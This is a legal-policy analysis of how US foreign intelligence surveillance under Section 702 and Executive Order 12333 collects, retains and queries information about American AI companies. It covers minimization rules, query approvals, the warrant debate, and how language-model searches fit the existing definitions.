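Suppose a foreign trade ministry official is arranging for an American AI company to build a data centre. The NSA can target the official because they are a foreigner abroad who knows a foreign government's plans, and its collection of the company's emails to the official is then incidental. Is it still incidental if the analyst picked this official over an equally senior colleague partly because of those emails?

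The statute refers to "the purpose" of the collection without explaining how to treat collection that has two. The most natural reading is that the targeting is lawful if the government would want the official's information even without the company's side of the correspondence. In 2017 Senator Ron Wyden proposed a stricter rule, which Congress did not adopt, that would have prohibited targeting if obtaining an American's communications was even a significant purpose. This case is probably permissible under present law but would be doubtful under Wyden's wording.

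Reviewers could look for signs of a pretext, such as analysts opening only the company's emails or stopping surveillance of the official as soon as the negotiations ended. The written explanation in the file would help less, because the official's position would justify the targeting whatever the analyst's purpose.

The text may also leave a gap for an agency that wants to know what the official tells colleagues about the American company but has no interest in the company's own emails. The agency could argue that this was not reverse targeting because it was not seeking the communications of anyone in the United States. It would still have to justify targeting the official as a source on an approved subject, and curiosity about the American company would not be enough.

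A British researcher in the London office of an American AI company does not become a US person by working there. The company's London subsidiary may not be a US person either, because the Pentagon manual says that a subsidiary incorporated abroad does not qualify even if an American company owns all of it.

The NSA could therefore target the researcher if it had good reason to think that they were reporting to a foreign intelligence service. It would then incidentally collect the researcher's emails to colleagues in California, which might include a great deal about unreleased models. Without some such link to an approved subject, the NSA could not lawfully target the researcher just because they knew the company's plans. If its real aim were to read what the Californians wrote, targeting the researcher would also be reverse targeting.

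**A foreign hacker using an American server.** Section 702 depends on where the person is, not where the machine is. If a hacker in Shanghai rents a server in Virginia, the NSA can target the hacker and require the hosting company to provide the data. An American internet address reveals little about the person behind it, so analysts may have to identify the hacker from working hours, reused tools and the accounts that paid for the server.

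If the hacker has instead broken into an American AI company's server and is sending commands through it, the NSA may not select the server's identifier, because the company is a US person and also uses the server. The government could seek an individual court order, or the company could consent to officials monitoring the intruder.

The hacker must also have some connection to an approved subject. In 2015 The New York Times and ProPublica reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the Justice Department had allowed the NSA to pursue hackers tied to foreign governments under this programme. The NSA had also wanted to pursue hackers without such ties. The government has still not acknowledged a certification for hacking, so a criminal gang extorting an AI company may fall outside Section 702.

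### Collection without a target

Under Executive Order 12333, the NSA can also target particular foreigners, for instance by intercepting the fund manager's calls on an overseas network. But unlike Section 702, the order permits bulk collection, in which an agency takes large amounts of data without first selecting anyone's number or address. Just Security cites SOMALGET, a programme that recorded virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

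If an American AI executive on holiday in Nassau had called the office while SOMALGET was running, the NSA would probably have recorded the call. Calling that collection incidental is a stretch if the word means that the agency was targeting somebody else, because it had not selected anyone. The Pentagon's definition still covers the call, because the agency did not deliberately seek it.

In an article by Mills Rodrigo for The Hill, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties organisation, argues that the executive order's ban on targeting Americans "hardly matters anymore", because people's data now travels around the world and bulk collection abroad will pick it up. The ban does do little to keep a company's data out of bulk collection, but it still matters to a company worried that the government might single it out.

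President Biden's Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, allows agencies to use signals intelligence collected in bulk for only six purposes. These include countering foreign espionage and cyber threats, either of which could easily involve an AI company. According to Just Security, agencies almost certainly collect more information under Executive Order 12333 than under Section 702, but the government publishes no figures that would confirm this.

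### Whether "incidental" is an honest word

Critics of the term point out that the collection of Americans' messages is foreseeable. Anyone who monitors hundreds of thousands of foreigners will collect what many Americans write to them. Nobody in the government seriously denies this, and the Oversight Board wrote in 2014 that incidental collection is neither accidental nor inadvertent.

They also assume that the quantity is large. ODNI estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023 and 89,138 in 2013, the first year for which the government published a figure. The number has risen every year except 2020. By contrast, 606 people or groups were targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require an individual court order, and 49 of them were US persons.

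The figure of 349,823 targets is not a precise count of people. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until it learns that two belong to the same user, which raises the figure, but a single target can also be a group or organisation with many members. Just Security warns that AI tools could help the NSA choose far more targets and so collect far more from Americans. ODNI attributes changes in the figure to factors such as world events and operational priorities, and does not mention AI as a cause of the recent growth.

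The target figures also do not show how many American messages the agencies hold. The best public evidence is old. In 2011 the surveillance court put the programme's total at more than 250 million internet communications a year. In 2014 The Washington Post examined about 160,000 intercepted conversations that Snowden had provided. Nine out of ten account holders in them were not targets, and nearly half of the files contained details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. Snowden's material was not a random sample, but it strongly suggests that the number of American messages is not trivial.

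Critics conclude from these premises that "incidental" is the wrong word. Just Security writes that the volume may be so large "as to strain the 'incidental' characterization". The government's defenders reply that the word describes whom the agency targeted, not how much it collected or whether the collection was expected. CERL, an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania, bases this reply on the ban on targeting Americans.

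The defenders are right about the definition. Courts used "incidental" in this sense long before Section 702. When police tap a suspect's telephone under a warrant, they do not need a separate warrant for each person who calls. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review applied the same reasoning to foreign intelligence in 2008.

The comparison with a police wiretap is weaker than it seems, because a judge must find probable cause before the police listen, while no judge approves individual targets under Section 702. The government argues that it needs no warrant to target foreigners abroad because they have no Fourth Amendment rights. The main disagreement is whether it can also collect an American's side of the conversation without a warrant.

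In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), a federal appeals court accepted the government's position but called the volume "vast, not de minimis", and said that this distinguished Section 702 from ordinary wiretaps. The judges held that the volume did not make the collection unconstitutional but did make the rules for handling the messages afterwards more important. The critics' evidence of a large volume is a better argument for stronger protection than against the term "incidental", which may still be correct.

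### The missing estimate

Members of Congress have asked since 2011 for an estimate of how many Americans' communications the programme collects. In June 2017 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, told senators that producing a meaningful estimate remained infeasible. Officials have argued that an email address does not reveal its owner's nationality, and that to determine it analysts would have to investigate strangers, which would intrude further on Americans' privacy.

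The objection has some force against an exact count but much less against a rough estimate. In 2011 the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of about 50,000 internet transactions, because the surveillance court wanted to know how many purely domestic messages the agency was acquiring by mistake. More than 30 civil liberties groups have said they would accept the limited intrusion of a similar review. In *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2022), Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University proposed a way for the NSA and email providers to compare encrypted records and learn only the totals. The government has still not published an estimate.

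Even that estimate would provide little information about AI companies. The proposals mostly concern messages with an American at one end, so they would miss emails like the fund manager's, in which two foreigners discuss an American company. To count those, someone would have to search the stored messages for company names or read a sample of the messages.

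## What agencies may keep about a company

Once an email provider has handed over the fund manager's messages, the NSA's minimization procedures govern how long it may keep the one about the American AI company. FISA requires these procedures to limit the collection and retention of non-public information about US persons, "consistent with the need" of the United States to obtain and share foreign intelligence. Congress wanted a balance between privacy and the government's needs, so the agencies do not have to delete everything that mentions an American.

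A company can give up this protection by consenting. The NSA accepts consent from an official or governing body authorised to speak for an organisation, and a company that wants the government's help after a break-in might readily give it.

### The latest published rules

The minimization procedures now in force and the surveillance court's March 2026 decision approving them are both secret. Wyden (2026) told Senate colleagues on 3 June that the court's opinion described "serious abuses" of Section 702 that affected Americans' rights. Outsiders cannot tell whether any agency kept material for too long, or whether the retention rules have changed.

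The most recent public versions date from 2025, and ODNI (2025) released them that September. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes them as very similar to the previous year's. The few revisions to the NSA's rules concerned lawyers' communications and the vetting of foreign travellers, and did not change the retention periods. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (July 2024) is therefore a reliable guide to the 2025 retention periods, and probably to the current ones.

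### What the analyst has to decide

An analyst who opens the manager's message first decides whether it is foreign or domestic. A message is foreign if at least one sender or recipient is outside the United States. The manager and the colleague are both abroad, so their message is foreign.

If the manager flew to San Francisco and emailed the AI company's executives from a hotel there, that message would be domestic. The NSA must promptly destroy a domestic message when it recognises one, unless the agency's director waives the rule in writing for that particular message. The director has to find that the NSA had properly targeted the sender or a recipient, and that the message meets at least one of these conditions:

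- it contains significant foreign intelligence
- it contains evidence of a crime
- the government needs it to understand a security weakness in its own systems
- it concerns an imminent threat of serious harm to life or property.

The condition about security weaknesses does not cover private networks, so an agency could keep a message revealing a weakness in an AI company's network only on another ground. The NSA treats everything it collected from the manager during the visit as domestic, including messages to colleagues back home, but it may still tell the FBI that the manager has arrived.

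The analyst also checks that a target sent or received the message. The NSA must destroy it if it only mentions a target.

Whether the NSA may keep a message also depends on whether it contains foreign intelligence information or evidence of a crime. The NSA must destroy information about a US person as soon as it can identify that information as "clearly not relevant" to the purpose of the collection and as containing no evidence of a crime. The word "clearly" weakens this duty, because an analyst who is unsure can leave the message where it is. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2014 that analysts rarely deleted messages under this rule. They have little reason to, since deleting a message risks losing something useful. The duty also doesn't apply to a message that nobody has read.

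The rules are much stricter when the NSA should not have targeted somebody. If Justice Department reviewers doubt that a target was properly chosen, the NSA has ten business days to start tracing everything it collected as a result and restricting its use. Once the department and ODNI confirm the mistake, the NSA has 30 days to destroy the material and to correct or recall any report containing it. An AI company mentioned in the mailbox of a wrongly chosen target would benefit even if it never learned of the mistake.

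### How long a message may stay

Agencies can keep most messages about an American company for up to five years, which the NSA counts from the expiry of the certification that authorised the collection. If the current rules keep the same formula, the NSA can keep a message it collected in April 2026, under the certification that expires in March 2027, until March 2032. By then a description of the company's technology would be mostly out of date, but the name of an employee whom a foreign intelligence service had once approached might still be useful.

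The 2024 rules allow longer or shorter periods in some circumstances:

| What the NSA holds | How long it may keep it |
|---|---|
| A foreign message about a US person that nobody has assessed | Five years after the certification expires |
| A foreign message that an analyst recognises as clearly irrelevant | No longer than it takes to destroy it |
| A message that the NSA could report with the US person's name included | No fixed limit |
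| A category of messages that the NSA's operations director has extended in writing | The period the director specifies |
| An encrypted message or file | As long as codebreakers need it, then five years from decryption |
| A domestic message kept only as evidence of a crime | Up to six months, unless the Attorney General extends the period |
| Material that the Justice Department needs for a lawsuit or prosecution | Until the department no longer needs it |

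The exception for encryption could matter a great deal to an AI company, because hackers often encrypt stolen files before moving them. If the NSA collects an encrypted archive of a company's files from a hacker's account, it may keep the archive for as long as it is trying to open it, and for another five years after it succeeds. The NSA can therefore keep some of a company's most sensitive files longer than it can keep ordinary conversations about the company.

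The grounds for naming a company in a report can also allow an agency to keep information about it beyond the five-year limit. One ground is that the company may be "the target of intelligence activities of a foreign power". Information about a foreign spy service's plan to break into an American lab would qualify, so the NSA could keep it indefinitely.

### The two tests for foreign intelligence information

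Under FISA, foreign intelligence information includes information about the United States' ability to protect itself against attacks and other grave hostile acts by foreign powers or their agents, sabotage, international terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, clandestine intelligence activities and, since 2024, the international trade in certain illicit drugs. It also includes information about a foreign power or territory that bears on national defence, national security or foreign affairs.

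Information only has to "relate to" one of these matters unless it concerns a US person, in which case it must be "necessary to" the matter. For example, an email about a foreign defence ministry's plan to buy a million AI chips meets the first test because the plan relates to American security. If the email also describes an American chip designer's unannounced product, that description has to meet the stricter test.

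FISA does not define "necessary". The House intelligence committee's 1978 report on the bill explained that the information had to be both important and required, not just useful or convenient. This rules out keeping a fact about a company just because it might be useful later, but it leaves analysts to judge what the government requires.

The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so information about AI has to qualify under one of the existing headings, most often as information about a foreign power that bears on national security. Spying on an AI company could also count as a clandestine intelligence activity.

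### The counternarcotics refusal

On 20 February 2025, the surveillance court refused the first counternarcotics certification only because the NSA's and CIA's rules on minimization and searching lacked a "necessary to" test. According to ODNI (2025), the judge thought the application generally lawful but held that, without the test, the rules violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The court approved the amended version on 9 April, according to ODNI's annual transparency report.

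The same judge had approved similar wording for the three existing certifications in 2024 and did so again in March 2025, between the refusal and the approval. In the March opinion, the judge explained that drugs were different because the targets did not need a connection to a foreign power, and the government's examples included people who had none. Such people would discuss many things besides drugs, so it was "virtually guaranteed" that many of their messages would not be foreign intelligence information. Many of those messages might concern Americans. The collection would also produce more evidence of ordinary crimes by Americans, which the NSA and CIA could pass to the police.

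The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also explained when each test applies. The judge used "relates to" when asking whether the rules for choosing targets did enough to limit what the agencies collected about Americans, because only foreigners may be targets. The stricter test applied when an agency's actions directly involved information about a US person, such as when it shared that information or searched with a US person's name. The stricter test therefore gives an AI company little protection until somebody wants to use a message about it.

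If Congress added AI to the definition, the same difficulty would probably return. Engineers at private foreign labs may have no link to a government, and they presumably talk about American companies constantly.

### Applying the tests to the manager's message

The fund manager's message contained a plan to hire a researcher and a claim about the AI company's progress. The hiring plan is more likely to qualify as foreign intelligence information. FISA's definition of a foreign power includes an entity that a foreign government directs and controls, so if the fund fits that description, its plans are information about a foreign power. A foreign state's efforts to acquire AI expertise plausibly relate to American security.

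But the plan also concerns the researcher, who may be a US person. The NSA presumes that anyone known to be in the United States is a US person until it has reason to think otherwise. The stricter test would therefore protect a researcher in California on a temporary work visa until an analyst learned about the visa. The company is a US person whatever the researcher's status.

Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether information about the researcher is necessary. One might argue that the government cannot tell what the fund is trying to acquire without knowing whose skills it wants. If the researcher specialises in running very large training jobs, that is a clue to what the foreign state plans to build. Another might answer that state funds hire people every day, and that one more job offer is useful background at most. The second view seems better on these facts. It would be hard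 to defend if the manager had added that the researcher should bring some code, or that an intelligence officer had suggested the name, because the message would then describe possible espionage and perhaps a crime.

Agencies would find it harder to justify keeping the claim that the company's newest model does most of the company's research engineering. The claim is about an American company, and the broad part of the definition covers only information "with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory". On a strict reading, the claim does not qualify, even if it is important to national security.

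An analyst who wanted to keep the information could reply that it also shows what the fund believes. A foreign state might act on that belief by buying shares in the company or speeding up its own AI programme, and a foreign power's beliefs are information about that power. This argument is quite strong if the manager was briefing the finance minister, but weak if he or she was gossiping with a friend at the fund.

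Even then, the analyst has to explain why the government needs the detail about the company. To understand the fund's plans, officials might need to know that it thinks an American lab has automated much of its research. They don't need the message as evidence that the lab has done so, because they can ask the company. The company could refuse or exaggerate, and the government might urgently need to know how fast AI is advancing, but these concerns only make the manager's hearsay more interesting, not more reliable.

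In practice, if the hiring plan justifies keeping the email, the claim about the company's research will probably stay in the database too, because the NSA's rules mostly deal with whole communications. Their example of irrelevant information is a communication that contains no foreign intelligence, and they do not require analysts to cut irrelevant sentences out of a message worth keeping. The analyst would have to separate the claim from the hiring plan only when writing a report.

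### The FBI's and CIA's copies

The FBI and CIA apply their own procedures to the unminimized messages they receive from the NSA, so their copies can outlast the NSA's.

The FBI's *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) allow staff to review raw material to decide whether it reasonably appears to be foreign intelligence information, necessary to understand such information or assess its importance, or evidence of a crime. They set one time limit for keeping unreviewed material and another for material that staff have reviewed but not found to meet this standard. In earlier published versions, the limit was five years for unreviewed material and longer for reviewed material. An agent who read the manager's message and reached no conclusion could therefore have extended the time the FBI was allowed to keep it.

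The FBI is also the agency most likely to treat a message about an AI company as evidence of a crime. Leon Ding's document for investors described reproducing Google's computing platform, so it would have been relevant to a trade-secrets prosecution even if no foreign government had been involved.

The 2025 opinion shows that the CIA removed from its procedures several examples of information it may keep indefinitely. The government told the court that suitable examples would appear in internal policy documents and training. The judge saw no legal problem with the removal, but it makes the rules less informative to outsiders. The opinion also shows that the CIA no longer counts people from other agencies as its own personnel if they work in its buildings but not under its direction, and that it does not let them see unminimized Section 702 material.

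### Rules outside FISA

If the NSA intercepted the same message from a foreign network under Executive Order 12333, different rules would apply. The order allows agencies to collect, keep and share foreign intelligence, "including such information concerning corporations or other commercial organizations". It defines foreign intelligence as information relating to the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or people, or of international terrorists. The definition has no stricter test for information about a US person.

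The hiring plan easily fits this definition because it is an intention of a foreign organisation. The claim about the AI company's progress still fits less well because it describes an American company, although an analyst could again present it as evidence of what the fund believes.

Agency procedures approved by the Attorney General under the order add further limits. The Pentagon's 2016 manual allows an agency to keep information about a US person permanently if it reasonably believes this is necessary for an authorised intelligence mission. This is easier to meet than FISA's similar test, because a detail about an American company may be necessary for a mission to follow foreign investment in AI without being necessary to national security. A separate annex from 2021 governs the NSA's signals intelligence.

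In a 2014 law, Congress set its own general limit of five years on how long agencies may keep private communications that they collect without a court order or a party's consent. One of the law's several exceptions applies when the agency reasonably believes that none of the parties is a US person. The fund manager's message falls within that exception even though it discusses an American company. Under the Section 702 rules, by contrast, mentioning the company is enough to subject the message to the five-year limit.

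Agencies may set tighter limits themselves. The CIA's 2017 guidelines generally let it keep unevaluated intercepted communications for five years and most other unevaluated material for up to 25. If a human source copied an AI company's stolen training plan from a hacker's laptop, the CIA might have up to 25 years to evaluate it.

No court reviews any of these procedures. If the Attorney General approves procedures with a gap like the one the judge found in the counternarcotics rules, an AI company has to rely on officials inside the government or on Congress to find it and insist on a change.

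### Trade secrets

None of the published rules gives an American company's trade secrets special protection against retention. They treat a secret method for training a model like any other non-public information about a US person.

By contrast, all four agencies with access to Section 702 material have detailed rules for communications between lawyers and clients. Suppose a hacker has stolen both a memo from an AI company's lawyers and a description of how the company trains its models. If the NSA recognises the memo as a communication between lawyer and client, it must destroy the memo or, if it appears to contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, refer it to the agency's general counsel. An analyst can assess the training description without consulting a lawyer, although it may be worth far more to the company. The FBI also has a category of "sensitive information", but in earlier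 published versions of its rules this covered matters such as religion, politics, medicine and sex.

Foreign companies have a protection that American ones lack. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 prohibits collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. No equivalent rule covers an American company's secrets that agencies find in a foreigner's mailbox, presumably because the agencies are not allowed to target the American company at all.

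The NSA may disclose unminimized material to a foreign government when it needs help with the language or technical content, so it could show the training description to an ally. The foreign government may use the material only for that purpose, must limit the number of people who see it, and must return or destroy it afterwards. These restrictions are sensible, but the company would have to rely on the ally to obey them.

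General law offers some protection against leaks. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises the disclosure. It punishes an analyst who passes a lab's methods to a competitor, but it neither requires the agency to delete those methods nor prevents disclosures that the minimization procedures allow. The Economic Espionage Act, under which prosecutors charged Ding, exempts otherwise lawful activity by the government.

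A company might worry most about contractors, since AI companies increasingly work for national-security agencies. The NSA's procedures treat contractors who work on its Section 702 operations under its direction as its own personnel. These contractors need the proper training to see raw intelligence, but the procedures do not exclude someone whose employer competes with a company mentioned in it. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules may exclude them.

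## Searching stored communications for a company

An analyst can search the database for the AI company's name and find the fund manager's message in seconds, along with anything else the agency's targets have written about the company. The NSA's *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained* notes that such a search, called a query, collects no new communications.

A query can still give the government information that no analyst had before. Suppose a trade official abroad mentions how much electricity the company wants for a new data centre, an engineer at a rival lab guesses when the company will release its next model, and a hacker keeps a list of the company's employee passwords. Each item reveals little by itself, and different analysts may be following the three targets. One search for the company's name retrieves all three items along with the manager's message, giving the agency something close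 to a file on a company it is not allowed to target.

Each agency can search only its own copy of the material. The FBI's copy is by far the smallest, because the bureau receives messages only from targets relevant to an open full national security investigation. According to ODNI, those were 3.02 percent of Section 702 targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600. An FBI agent could find the manager's message only if the bureau was already investigating something connected with the manager, such as the fund's approaches to American researchers. If an agent searches for the company and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that foreign spies are leaving it alone.

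### What counts as searching for a company

Stricter rules apply when an analyst uses a "United States person query term". The NSA's *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) define this as a term reasonably likely to identify one or more specific US persons, alone or in combination with other information. Examples include names, street addresses and corporate identification numbers. A product's brand name, such as "Boeing 737", does not count even if it includes the manufacturer's name, unless the analyst is using it to find information about a specific US person.

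The procedures do not mention AI companies, but their definition suggests these answers:

| What the analyst types | Is it a US person term? |
|---|---|
| "OpenAI" | Yes, because it is a company's name |
| The company's web domain | Yes, because it identifies one company |
| An engineer's work email address | Yes, probably even if the engineer is a foreigner abroad, because the domain identifies the company |
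| "GPT-5", to find out which models a Chinese developer copied | Probably not, because it is a product name |
| "GPT-5", to find out what OpenAI plans to release next | Yes, because the analyst wants information about OpenAI |
| "American AI labs" | Probably not, because it identifies no specific company |

The two searches for "GPT-5" would return the same messages and differ only in the analyst's intention, which an auditor may find hard to check. The exception for products makes sense for aircraft and cars, which many people own and discuss without interest in the manufacturer. It is riskier for AI, because foreigners who discuss an unreleased model are usually discussing its developer's confidential research.

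### The test and who must approve

A search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information, whatever term it uses. Under the NSA's rules, this means the analyst must be trying to find such information, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and tailor the search to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. For example, an analyst who knows that a foreign intelligence service attacked Google last week has a purpose and a factual basis. But a search for "Google" alone would return an enormous number of irrelevant messages, so the analyst should add the hackers' known tools or the dates of the attack.

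An NSA analyst also needs approval from the agency's lawyers before using a US person term to search the contents of messages. The approval lasts up to a year and the lawyers can renew it, so they do not have to consider each search separately. An analyst searching only metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, has to record the supporting facts but does not need the lawyers' approval.

The FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) apply the same three-part test but require approval for searches of metadata as well as contents. An agent must write down the factual basis, then get permission from a supervisor or an attorney unless the search could help to prevent death or serious injury. The agent generally may not search solely for evidence of a crime. The bureau's deputy director must normally approve a search for a politician, a political organisation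 or a journalist. This requirement does not cover AI companies, so a supervisor can approve a search for OpenAI.

Earlier published rules for the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) required a written justification for searching message contents with a US person term, but not a lawyer's prior approval.

These controls cover Section 702 material. Just Security notes that the FBI has no specific rules on searching for Americans in information collected under Executive Order 12333. The FBI must have a "valid purpose" and obey the law in general.

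### The 2025 figures

ODNI publishes three main totals for searches that use US person terms, and each has its own counting rule:

| Searches | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | What ODNI counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CIA and NCTC, including message contents | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 | Each distinct term once, however often analysts use it |
| NSA, metadata only | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 | Every search |
| FBI, contents and metadata | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 | Each distinct term once, in years running from December to November |

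The first total slightly overstates the number of terms in use, because the NSA counts every term its lawyers approve, even if no analyst uses it. The FBI's batch tool, which runs many searches at once, inflates the third total. If one term in a batch of 50 refers to an American, the bureau counts all 50 as US person searches. Adding the totals would be misleading, because two agencies may have used the same term.

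The FBI's total rose by about a third in 2025, an increase ODNI describes as slight. The total was still far below the 57,094 recorded in 2023, before Congress tightened the rules.

The FBI used an estimated 786 terms mainly to protect the US person it was searching for. Another 3,934 terms referred to the target or subject of an FBI investigation. The bureau started tracking both categories only on 1 January 2025, a month into its reporting year, and left out searches whose purpose the user was unsure about. Within those limits, protective terms made up about a tenth of the total. An AI company's domain would count as a protective term if an agent searched for it to find out whether foreign hackers had got into the company's network.

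No published count separates companies from individuals. One company can account for many terms if analysts search for its name, its domain and several employees' addresses. The 786 protective terms could refer to hundreds of companies or to a few companies with many addresses.

### The argument over warrants

Critics want a judge to approve searches for Americans. An amendment that would have required a warrant failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 vote. Congress instead wrote the FBI's approval rules into law, restricted searches for evidence of crimes, and ordered the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for a US person within 180 days. It was responding to FBI violations that, as Just Security recounts, the surveillance court had called "persistent and widespread". They included searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors.

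The case of Agron Hasbajrami has given critics their main victory in court. The FBI arrested Hasbajrami, a permanent resident, in 2011 as he tried to board a flight on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and only later learned that some of the evidence came from Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), a federal appeals court held in 2019 that the government had not needed a warrant to collect his emails with foreigners. But the court treated searching the stored emails for him as a separate event that the Fourth Amendment also governs, and it sent the case back to the trial court.

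In a ruling made public in early 2025, the trial judge held that such a search presumptively requires a warrant. Courts recognise an exception for foreign intelligence when getting a warrant would probably hinder the government. But these searches had taken place over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that a warrant would have frustrated them. Hasbajrami still lost, because the agents had reasonably relied on procedures that the surveillance court had approved. His second appeal was pending in March 2026. The surveillance court took the opposite view in 2024, so judges disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant.

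The strongest argument for requiring a warrant starts from the ban on targeting Americans. To target an American, the government must show a judge probable cause. Under the present rules, it can collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners, then search them for that American's messages with only its own officials' approval. The appeals court in Hasbajrami's case warned that this begins to resemble a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Internal approval is also a weak safeguard if the officials who approve a search share the motives of those who request it.

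Defenders of the present rules reply that officials often run a search at the start of an inquiry, when they have a lead but nothing like probable cause. Probable cause is even harder to show when an AI company is the victim of hackers, because there may never be reason to believe that the company is a foreign agent or has committed a crime. Speed matters too, since an intruder can copy a company's files while lawyers are still drafting the application.

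A 2026 staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or PCLOB, describes searches for US persons by the NSA, CIA and NCTC as having "remained relatively low". They are low compared with the FBI's earlier numbers, but the three agencies' combined total doubled between 2023 and 2024. A low total is also little evidence that each search was justified. In 2023, before President Trump removed its Democratic members, a majority of the board recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches for US persons. For foreign intelligence searches, the judges would have applied the existing test of whether the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence information. This test would meet the objection about victims better than a probable-cause warrant, because officials would not have to accuse the victim of anything. Court approval would still take time,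 so the requirement would need an exception for emergencies.

### Does a company need a warrant's protection?

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that they cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. The ruling in Hasbajrami's case concerned a person's own emails. An AI company could make a similar argument about its emails to a foreign ministry, and perhaps about internal files that a hacker had stolen. It would have a much weaker constitutional claim over the fund manager's message, because people generally have no Fourth Amendment right in other people's conversations. Congress could go further than the Constitution and require a warrant for any search that uses a company's name.

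Political misuse is almost as much a danger for companies as for individuals. An administration in a dispute with an AI company over regulation or a government contract might want to know what foreigners say about the company's finances or safety problems. The current rules forbid a search for that purpose, but a plausible story about foreign spies would be enough to make one look legitimate.

The argument about victims is stronger for AI companies than for most individuals, because these companies hold files that foreign governments want to steal. But a company can often avoid the problem by consenting to the search. The warrant amendment that failed in 2024 made exceptions for consent, emergencies and searches using the technical signatures of malicious software. Consent works less well if officials suspect one of the company's executives, or if asking for it would reveal how they learned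 of the attack. On balance, the need to protect AI companies is a better reason for generous exceptions to a warrant rule than for having no rule.

### The secret ruling on filters

When the surveillance court renewed its approval of Section 702 on 17 March 2026, the judge objected to tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to filter what they have collected. The opinion is secret, but Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* cites a New York Times report that the court ordered the agencies to redesign the tools. The judge reasoned that narrowing the results of a search for a foreign target to one American's messages amounts to a search for that American.

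Suppose an analyst searches for the foreign trade official who is negotiating with an American AI company, and gets 20,000 messages. A menu beside the results lists everyone who has corresponded with the official. If the analyst clicks on the company's sales director, the screen shows only the company's side of the negotiations. The effect is the same as searching for an American's name, though the analyst has not typed one. Under the NSA's procedures, sorting results by their attributes, such as by date or time, is not a query. The agencies might have thought that filtering by correspondent was not a query either.

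The surveillance court's 2025 opinion described an FBI tool called the "Advanced Filter Function", which let users review the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department concluded that selecting those people amounted to a new query, and the FBI switched the tool off. The government lacked adequate records to determine whether those queries had followed the rules. The official figures could therefore be too low, because they omit any search that the system did not record as a US person query.

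VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says the filters let analysts extract Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires. Talking points that Nextgov/FCW obtained describe the problem more mildly, saying the proposed approach "could present deficiencies". According to the talking points, the administration had until 16 April to fix the problem or appeal. Whether the agencies have since fixed it is not public.

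In a letter of 3 June, Senator Wyden directed senators to a classified letter with details of the opinion. He also wrote that searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why. Wyden has read the opinion, so his account deserves weight, but he was trying to persuade colleagues to vote against any renewal that lacked reforms.

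The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked for the opinion to be released by 15 May. The administration's documents describe a review for release within 180 days, which ended on 13 September. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued ODNI for the opinion on 24 November. The government had still not released it by early December.

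### When a language model does the searching

The controls on searching for Americans are designed for searches that use a name or another identifier. Just Security points out that a language model can search by meaning instead. An analyst could ask which American AI labs are being targeted for recruitment by foreign state funds, and the model could read thousands of messages and list the companies. The list might include the fund manager's target even if the manager had called it only "the San Francisco people". The model could also wrongly attribute the manager's claim to a different company.

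The analyst's question would probably count as a query, which the NSA defines as using "one or more terms" to retrieve information, so it would have to pass the three-part test. But the question contains nothing likely to identify a specific company, so on the published definitions the analyst would not need a lawyer's approval, and ODNI's totals would not include it. A keyword search for "AI" and "recruit" could also turn up company names, but a person would have to read the messages to find them. The model can produce a profile of each company in one step.

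Other uses are harder to classify. The NSA's rules exempt "processing" from the definition of a query, including machine-initiated work to "identify, curate, label, or organize" information. A model that labelled every message with the companies it mentioned could therefore be exempt. The exemption ends when the system presents information for a person to inspect, or uses it for intelligence analysis without a person inspecting it. An analyst who then clicked on one company's label would be selecting the messages that mention it, much as if they had typed its name.

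A daily summary that a model writes without being asked may meet neither definition. It is not processing, because it presents information to a person, and it is not clearly a query, because nobody has used a term to retrieve anything. The FBI's definition of a query has no exemption for processing, so the bureau would find it harder to justify unapproved labelling. But that definition also depends on the use of terms, so it is just as unclear whether it covers an unprompted summary.

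If a model working as an agent finds a company's name and then searches for it, that search should count as a US person query. The NSA's definition does not require a human to choose the term, but the rules are written for a person with a purpose and a factual basis, and they require a record of who conducted the search. To comply, the agency would have to make the model wait for a lawyer's approval before searching the contents of messages for the company.

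The reported reasoning in the March opinion favours this reading. If clicking on a name in a menu counts as a search for an American, the court is applying a test based on what a tool does rather than what the analyst types. That test could also cover a model that sorts its answer by company, though the government has not published any decision applying it to language models.

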